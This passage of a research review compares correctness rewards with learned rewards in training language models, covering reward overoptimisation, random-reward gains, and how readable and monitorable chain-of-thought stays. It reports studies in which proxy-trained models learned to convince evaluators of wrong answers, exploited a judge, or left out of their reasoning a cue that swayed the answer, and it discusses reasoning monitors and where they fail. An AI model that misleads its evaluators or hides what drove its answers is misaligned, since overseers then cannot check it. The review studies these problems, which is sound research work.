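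The comparison between the two rewards is more reliable than the check on the code. If both runs used the same cut stories, cutting alone can't explain why one model fooled people more than the other. The difference was that the correctness reward depended on the right answer, while the proxy had almost no information about it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward carries no information about correctness. It is much weaker evidence about a reward model that tracks correctness imperfectly, which is what most developers have.

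### Two tests against all the tests

The programming task has milder versions of the same fault. The training code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues say in one place that this affected roughly 30% of problems and in another that it affected 35%. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit favoured dense code, which would make the trained model's programs harder to read for reasons unrelated to human approval. The limit presumably applied to the correctness run as well, so it better explains the change from the initial model than the difference in results between the two rewards.

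A more basic limitation is that both programming rewards came from running tests, not from a network trained on human judgements. The programming results therefore compare a few tests with many tests, rather than a learned reward with a true one.

Wen and colleagues defend the two-test rule because it agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as a second human did. But that agreement doesn't make the two kinds of reward interchangeable in training. People who judge code also look at how it is written. A reward model trained on their verdicts might have learned to score short, clearly named functions higher and to penalise the long tangle of loops that one of the evaluators couldn't follow. Neither the two-test rule nor the full test suite gives any weight to readability. The loss of readability under the proxy may therefore be a side effect of rewarding tests rather than of imitating people.

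This half of the study may be more useful to developers who train on automatic checks than to those who train on human approval. A developer whose tests check little is using much the same reward as the proxy run, and may well call it a correctness reward.

### Payment and stated confidence

The way Wen and colleagues paid programming evaluators creates a separate problem for the claim that the evaluators became "confident and calibrated". Let p be an evaluator's estimate of the chance that their verdict is right.

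| Stated confidence in the verdict | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 |

Claiming 100% confidence pays more than claiming 75% when 1 + 8p > 2 + 2p, or p > 1/6. An evaluator who picks the likelier verdict always has a p of at least 1/2, so full confidence always paid best. An evaluator who was 75% certain could expect $3.50 for reporting that honestly and $7 for claiming 100%.

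Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a proper scoring rule", meaning a rule under which people earn most by stating their real confidence. They could have used a proper rule with the same highest and lowest payments. For a stated confidence c, it would pay 9 − 8(1 − c)² dollars for a right verdict and 9 − 8c² for a wrong one. Full confidence would still earn $9 or $1, but 75% would now earn $8.50 or $4.50, and "unsure" would earn $7. Someone who is 75% certain would expect $7.50 from reporting that confidence and $7 from either claiming full confidence or answering "unsure".

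Many of the evaluators' mistaken verdicts on the proxy-trained model's programs carried 75% confidence, so they weren't simply reporting whatever confidence paid best. Their answers contained some information about how sure they felt. But calibration can improve even without such information. If evaluators always claim 100% confidence, their calibration improves when the programs become easier to judge, because more of their verdicts are correct.

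Question-answering evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they reported, so they had no financial reason to overstate it. In programming, "unsure" was the honest option that paid least. The payments may therefore explain part of the difference between the two tasks after correctness training, when people often chose "unsure" about answers but grew more confident about programs. Comparisons within one task are safer because the payments were the same for every model.

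### How precise the numbers are

The false positive rate for each correctness-trained model rests on the wrong outputs among only 160. Suppose there were 80, a round number chosen for illustration. For a rate near one half, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{80}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such rates, it is about 7.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends some 15 points in each direction. A measured rise of 5 points under the correctness reward would fit with no rise at all, and also with a rise as large as the 18 points that the proxy produced in programming.

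The real uncertainty is probably larger, because ten people judged all the programs and one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. With eight wrong programs per person, even a correlation of 0.05 between the same person's verdicts raises the standard error of a single rate from 5.6 to 6.5 points. Calibration is harder still to estimate, because it requires an accuracy for each confidence level. If 160 verdicts are spread evenly over five levels, each level has 32, and an accuracy of 75% at one level has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

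The 160 questions came from a set that Wen and colleagues had assembled to compare the initial model with the proxy-trained one. On four fifths of the questions in that set, those two models were either both right or both wrong. The set suited that comparison, but a third model's results on it may not match its results on the whole dataset.

The samples were large enough to show the proxy's effects, but the correctness reward could plausibly have a much smaller effect. It would take a much bigger study to tell whether correctness training makes people slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, slightly less likely, or neither. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, researchers would need about 1,570 wrong outputs from each model. Judging them at ten minutes per program would take roughly 260 hours per model, compared with 150 hours for the entire original study.

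## Does a correctness reward make models right more often than a learned reward does?

Researchers can measure accuracy without paying people to read outputs, so they have far more evidence about accuracy than about persuasion. On tasks with checkable answers, most of that evidence favours the correctness reward. But few experiments change only the reward, and some gains credited to the correctness reward also appear when the reward is random.

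### How far training can push a learned reward

Training against a learned reward usually helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training continues. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the study used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. Gao and his co-authors labeled pairs of responses with the gold model, used those labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, and then trained a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

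The gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the drift from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd*. At e times that distance, the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when KL is about 7, and returns to zero when KL is about 55. Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so they peaked later and higher. If β were 0.4, the peak would be 1.79, at a KL of about 20.

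More training data for the proxy also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and his co-authors found no explicit law for it. Penalising drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preferences.

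A perfect correctness reward has no such peak, because it is itself the true standard. But a good learned reward may do nearly as well if training stops before the peak. The gold score measured preference rather than correctness, so these experiments don't show how many right answers a model loses after the peak.

### DeepSeek's choice

The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to train for a long time, which is when over-optimisation matters most. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base through reinforcement learning alone. The model was rewarded for correct final answers or programs that passed test cases, and for using the required format. The developers avoided learned rewards for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation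 and complicated the process.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data ended, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but more conventional post-training. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

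These results show that a correctness reward can produce very large gains, but they don't show that a learned reward would have failed. DeepSeek did not publish a run that trained the same model on the same reasoning problems with a learned reward. The nearest evidence is a run that used a "helpfulness" reward model. During that run, the reward rose while the model's performance fell on Codeforces, a programming competition site. The reward model had been trained on 66,000 comparisons on questions that involved no reasoning, so it was poorly suited to improving programs.

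Learned rewards did less harm when their use was limited. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek used preference rewards on general questions only during the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and kept the automatic checks for reasoning. Over all 1,700 steps, the AIME score rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of post-training, recommends a similar division and advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever possible.

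### Changing only the reward

*Tulu 3* makes a more direct comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It trained the same starting model either on the answer check alone or on the check plus a reward model's score, with six different penalties for drifting from that model. The check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the reward model made average performance across other tasks more erratic. *Tulu 3* did not test the reward model alone, so the experiment shows that adding a learned score to a good check can make results worse, but not how well a learned score works by itself. A reward model was still useful elsewhere in training, because PPO's value function, which predicts future reward, worked best when it started as a copy of one.

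In *Tulu 3*, training on a correctness reward after preference training made the final models modestly more accurate. The eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K and rose from 62.3% to 63.0% on MATH.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds correctness signals to the score from ArmoRM, an existing learned reward model. A language model checks factual claims and writes short programs that test whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as a length limit. On the hard setting of a benchmark for choosing the better of two responses, ArmoRM alone chose correctly 34.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the combined system did so 60.2% of the time. The researchers then trained the same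 seven-billion-parameter model on preferred responses picked by each scorer. The model trained on the combined system's choices did consistently better on several benchmarks. Because this was preference training on fixed pairs rather than reinforcement learning, the model had less opportunity to exploit either scorer.

A learned judge can also beat a mechanical check. *VerIF* (2025) trained one model to follow instructions using code checks, a language-model judge, or both. The combination worked best, and code checks alone did much worse. Code couldn't check "soft" requirements, such as style, which made up about 77.7% of the requirements in the training data. Reward grew fastest during training with the judge alone, but *VerIF* suggests that the model may have been exploiting the judge.

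How much the score covers therefore matters at least as much as whether a network or a program produces it. A learned reward can also raise accuracy greatly on its own, as it did when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave their reward model the full stories. The case for correctness rewards is strongest when the check covers nearly everything that makes an output right, as with a numerical answer.

### More frequent right answers or new abilities?

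Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that RLVR raises accuracy but argue that it does so by making answers the base model could already produce more frequent. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually estimate this from n attempts, of which c are right, as

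$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, two right answers in ten attempts give a pass@3 of 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one on 30% of attempts and the hard one on 2%. After training, the model solves the easy one on 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
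| pass@10 | 58% | 50% |
| pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate, but given enough attempts, the base model solves more problems.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models on the Minerva benchmark, the base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They also checked whether the base models were just guessing final answers. Of 25 very hard GSM8K questions that the base model sometimes answered correctly, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning.

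Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised pass@k at every k plotted.

The gain in pass@1 benefits someone who asks a question once. The base model's rare successes are useful only to people with a checker to pick the right answer out of 128. A correctness reward uses the checker during training, so users don't need one later. Yue and colleagues didn't test learned rewards, so their result isn't evidence that a learned reward would preserve more of the base model's range.

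The dispute is partly about where to set k, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after enough attempts, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. They used up to 1,024 on some problems, a practical number. They left open whether much more training would change the result. Sampling 32 responses per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly.

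Other papers report gains beyond the base model's range. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found them on newly generated arithmetic problems when the reward was accurate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of training problems, can also produce them. The evidence from Yue and colleagues therefore seems to reflect particular models and training methods, not a limit on correctness rewards in general.

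### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a different challenge by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. They measured the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
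| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The correct answer, with one training question | 26.0 points |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| The required format | 13.8 points |

If the random-reward run is the control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on rewarding correct answers. Without that control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the correctness reward. But random rewards mostly failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families, so the result doesn't justify discounting every RLVR gain by three quarters.

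Random rewards favour no answer on average, so it is odd that they help at all. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.90 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never restricts increases for that token. Over many random updates, likely tokens tend to become likelier. This model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well, and training amplified that tendency.

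Other researchers suspect memorisation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement on the generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, some of the apparent gain in mathematical ability under either reward was not real.

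*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both explanations. It argues that the clipping effect is too weak to provide a useful signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also argues that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it gives fewer wrong responses that can be rewarded by chance.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores and found discrepancies. If an unsuitable prompt or answer format makes the starting model look worse than it is, training can seem to improve its mathematics by teaching it the format. Qwen gained 13.8 points from a format reward, which suggests how large this effect might be.

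The newest experiments show that memorisation is an incomplete explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. It compared a version from the end of general training with a slightly later one that had begun training on more specialised data. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the responses came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The difference between the two versions' gains must therefore come from what they had already learned.

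With random rewards, one of the later version's 16 runs on the earlier version's responses went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy, but the mean gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. A developer could find the exceptional run only by measuring accuracy, so choosing it would reintroduce information about correctness.

The gain from a correctness reward also depends on the starting model. Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% and gave them the same training with a correctness reward. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. A large gain may therefore be due as much to the model as to the reward, and a comparison between rewards is hard to interpret unless both start from the same model.

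Random-reward controls are still useful with newer models. *VeriLogic* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on logic problems and raised its accuracy from 90.00% to 92.70% with a real reward, but a random reward raised it to 91.94%. On a test of 1,700 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the real reward's 0.76-point advantage could be noise.

Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment accidentally includes something close to a control for the effect of reinforcement learning itself, because its reward models scored answers without access to the story. Accuracy rose only under the correctness reward, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the rise.

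## What happens to explanations when only the answer is graded?

The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness answered first and explained afterwards, and its explanations were unconvincing. Reasoning models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the reward, but only by changing the answer.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this in a formula. If x is the question, z the written reasoning and y the right answer, the expected reward is

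$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers every possible piece of reasoning, weighting each by how often the model writes it and how often the right answer follows. Two models with the same sum get the same reward, even if one writes clear solutions and the other writes fragments no person could follow.

Grading only the answer doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning, but training still changes it. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a muddled sentence in a correct response becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem. If muddled sentences are equally common in correct and incorrect responses, these changes cancel on average, but a finite training run can still make them more or less common by chance. Habits that lead to correct answers become more common whether or not they help a reader. For instance,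 solving a problem three ways may catch mistakes, but it triples what a reader has to check. A large enough penalty for moving away from the starting model limits all these changes.

### School mathematics in 45 seconds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested how well people could check the solutions of a model rewarded only for right answers. They used PPO to train a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which already had some extra training on human-written mathematics, on grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At about 8,000 steps accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

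The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version, so the trained model's higher accuracy couldn't make their task easier or harder. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The decline was greatest on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

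The 45-second time limit makes it hard to tell whether solutions were too confusing or just too long. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through only 180 words in that time, so contractors may have run out of time on solutions they could otherwise have followed. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped training at a less accurate but more readable version, though they knew of no principled way to choose one. Instead, they rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check.

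DeepSeek had a different problem with R1-Zero, which it trained without any worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, both common in the base model's training data. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. For an English question, reasoning with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones would score 0.9.

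Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The drop suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat, although any additional reward can divert training from accuracy. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. A model can therefore give users a readable account of an answer while its reasoning remains hard to follow, which is a problem mainly for anyone who wants to check how it reached the answer.

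### Does the written reasoning do any work?

A model may need reasoning that people can't read, or it may write readable reasoning that has no effect on its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how clear the reasoning is separately from how much the answer depends on it.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens and made the model answer immediately. They recorded p_k, the probability that the model then gave to the answer it had chosen after all T tokens of reasoning. The measure compares each p_k with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

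$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability p. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero, because the answer was already that probable before the model wrote any reasoning.

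*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) is whether someone could follow the reasoning to an answer without seeing the question. Yu and colleagues deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning t, leaving t′. GPT-4o-mini then read t′ and gave the answer it led to, once with the question q and once without:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\,\big]$$

Here ŷ is GPT-4o-mini's answer, and SR is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. Reasoning can pass this test with steps missing or with a clearly stated mistake, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

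The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model with no earlier RLVR training, on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Values after training were related to values before it, especially for SR, where the rank correlation was 0.62. Models tended to end with clear reasoning on tasks where their reasoning was already fairly clear.

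A low CIR doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. If the model in the example had found its answer in the first tenth of the text and spent the rest checking it, CIR would be only about 0.05. Yu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning helped by training the model again to answer without it. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the versions that answered directly were about 5 points more accurate on average, but on the other tasks they were 18 points less accurate. So the model could generally do without written reasoning that scored badly on both measures. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", placeholder text from its instructions.

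SR and CIR both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. Below that threshold, SR fell on 63% of tasks. Across all 40 tasks, accuracy gains correlated with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but not significantly with gains in CIR (0.17). One plausible reason is that shortcuts can produce small accuracy gains, but very large gains usually require the model to work through the steps.

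The threshold does not always hold. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size also mattered. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks, whereas SR generally improved for one with seven billion.

### Two ways to keep the steps

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model couldn't produce good reasoning on some tasks often enough for RLVR to reinforce it. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected step-by-step solutions from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. Before RLVR, they trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers.

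| Worked examples before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples made a large difference. Clear reasoning did not reduce accuracy on these tasks. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets.

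This benefit may not last. Kirchner and colleagues' model had also learned from human-written solutions before its reinforcement learning, and its reasoning still became unintelligible. But their runs were much longer. Their contractors judged solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, whereas Yu and colleagues trained for about 156 steps per task, assuming they used each of the 20,000 examples once in batches of 128. Yu and colleagues also limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens, which left less room for repetition.

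Their other remedy needs no worked examples. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

Setting α and β to 1 gave the best results. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. Final accuracy stayed about the same, although it rose more slowly at first with the CIR reward. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because neither gives information about how to solve them.

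Adding SR to the reward means that GPT-4o-mini's output now affects training, and the model being trained could exploit this, for example by restating the question in its reasoning to raise its score. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. But neither version requires the steps to be sound, so reasoning that contains a clear mistake can still earn the extra reward.

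### Reasoning that reveals what influenced the answer

People also read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer, such as whether it relied on a hint or was trying to please the user. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can tell this from the reasoning. It differs from legibility because a solution can be easy to check and still leave out a hint that determined the answer.

Earlier researchers had found that monitorability often improves early in RLVR, even though the training doesn't reward it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that this depends on the training data. They trained two small models on different kinds of problem. In their main test, they added hints to questions and had another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor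 flags, multiplied by the share of other answers that it clears. A monitor that flagged answers by coin toss would score 0.25.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

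The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use each model's best score in the first 300 steps. Still, most of the improvement came early, and on mathematics some of it was later lost. Instruction-following data, where the reward depends on meeting stated constraints, helped most at first. It also helped after 600 steps on the other data, when another 600 steps on instruction following raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

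Monitorability did not consistently improve with performance. Allowing longer responses during training on mathematics slightly improved performance but lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on very hard problems gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to rise as outputs became less varied and as attention to the prompt increased, attention being the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. More attention from the answer to the reasoning went with lower monitorability. A model might therefore mention a hint even though its reasoning has little influence on its answer, which they call a possible "false sense of monitorability". To check, they altered the end of the reasoning and measured whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability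 scores for the larger model, but agreement varied more across subjects for the smaller one.

These results are more encouraging than those of Yu and colleagues, but Xiong and colleagues started with models that already wrote long reasoning, while Yu and colleagues used models that had not been trained to do so. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can mention a hint in reasoning that is otherwise too vague to check.

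Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared finished models instead of following them through training. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a cue made a model switch its answer, they checked whether its reasoning described the cue's effect on the answer, and didn't count reasoning that only repeated the cue. With the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning met this standard 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", the rates were near zero for all the models.

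The gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. R1's training also included worked examples and preference rewards, and reasoning models wrote two to five times as much as the others, which gave them more opportunities to mention a cue. Llama-70B's explanations almost never mentioned the professor's influence at first, but they did so 48% of the time after the model was trained to imitate R1's reasoning. A model can therefore learn to mention such influences without any reinforcement learning of its own.

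Chua and Evans found that a learned reward could discourage models from admitting that a cue influenced them, if it scores the reasoning as well as the answer. They collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one admitted the cue's influence, and asked GPT-4o to score them for following instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o scored the response without the admission higher 63–71% of the time, depending on the model. A check of the final answer alone would have scored both responses equally. GPT-4o was standing in for reward models that Chua and Evans couldn't access, so this is indirect evidence about how other models came to hide the influence of cues.

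### Drift into private language

Language drift is a change towards unusual or ungrammatical wording, or towards new meanings for ordinary words. Sullivan and Koller give examples from current models. One is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Some users call this style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. Another example is the stranger fragments in the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, including "Ear illusions." Neither example shows that a correctness reward caused the drift.

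To study the cause, Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average KL divergence between the reasoning and answer people would write for a question and those the model writes. They prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift, since a model's reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering its reward. Supervised training, in which a model imitates fixed examples, keeps drift within a finite limit. The proof doesn't show that drift will happen, and it leaves out the penalty many RLVR runs include for moving away from the starting model.

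Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable at the frontier without harming performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because drift as they define it can grow even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose that people who write sound reasoning still give a particular wrong answer 10% of the time. If a model writes exactly the same reasoning but gives that wrong answer once in a thousand times, its drift is 0.37. At once in a million it is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as drift. They did not test whether limiting drift lowers performance. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is some evidence that it can, although people who speak two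 languages also mix them, so mixing languages may not be a drift away from human reasoning.

The researchers compared RLVR with supervised training on GSM8K, using three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Other small models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted the answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from different supervised runs, so RLVR seems to have changed the reasoning differently in each run.

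Sullivan and Koller attribute drift to a model having to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly needed to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma could solve very few. The results also fit the pattern Yu and colleagues found. By the measure that determined the reward, accuracy rose by 59 points for Qwen, 21 for Llama and 11 for Gemma, so reasoning held up only where the gain was above 50 points. Three models are too few to separate these explanations. Kirchner and colleagues' result suggests that novelty isn't the only cause, because their model was already good at grade-school mathematics and still became unintelligible.

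### Reasoning for weaker readers

If models become more capable than their overseers, weaker models may have to check much of the stronger models' reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well two weak models could use reasoning from 12 much stronger, openly available ones. They gave the weak models longer and longer portions of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, science and logic, and let them finish the problem each time. *Transfer utility* is the weak models' average accuracy across all portions.

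GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Its reasoning was fairly concise and may have skipped steps that a weaker model needed. Among the larger models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the next highest accuracy at 70%, behind only the two GPT-OSS models. They ranked first and third for transfer utility, and their reasoning was long and repetitive.

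Roytburg and colleagues provide only weak evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility. They report a correlation of −0.39 and present it as a trade-off, but the rankings they give for the 12 models correlate at only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a correctness reward.

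Transfer utility helped predict how well a weak model could check mathematics. When the researchers inserted errors into the reasoning, one weak monitor's precision, the share of its warnings that were justified, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the monitors didn't know enough to tell whether the facts in the reasoning were true, even when the steps were clear.

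Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with three open reward models. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores barely correlated with transfer utility. Replacing the answer check with one of these reward models would therefore do little to train a model to write reasoning that weaker models could use.

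## Can people tell when a more accurate model is wrong?

The mistakes that a more accurate model still makes may be harder to spot. Training tends to remove easy mistakes first, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. Evaluators can score well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right, so their overall scores can hide both problems.

### Why evaluators' scores rise as models improve

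In a hypothetical example, one evaluator accepts every answer. Another checks carefully, accepting 90% of right answers and rejecting 70% of wrong ones. Each judges 1,000 answers from a model that is 60% accurate and 1,000 from a model that is 95% accurate.

| | 60% accurate model | 95% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 50 |
| Score of the evaluator who accepts everything | 60% | 95% |
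| Errors that evaluator catches | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the careful evaluator | 82% | 89% |
| Errors that evaluator catches | 280 | 35 |
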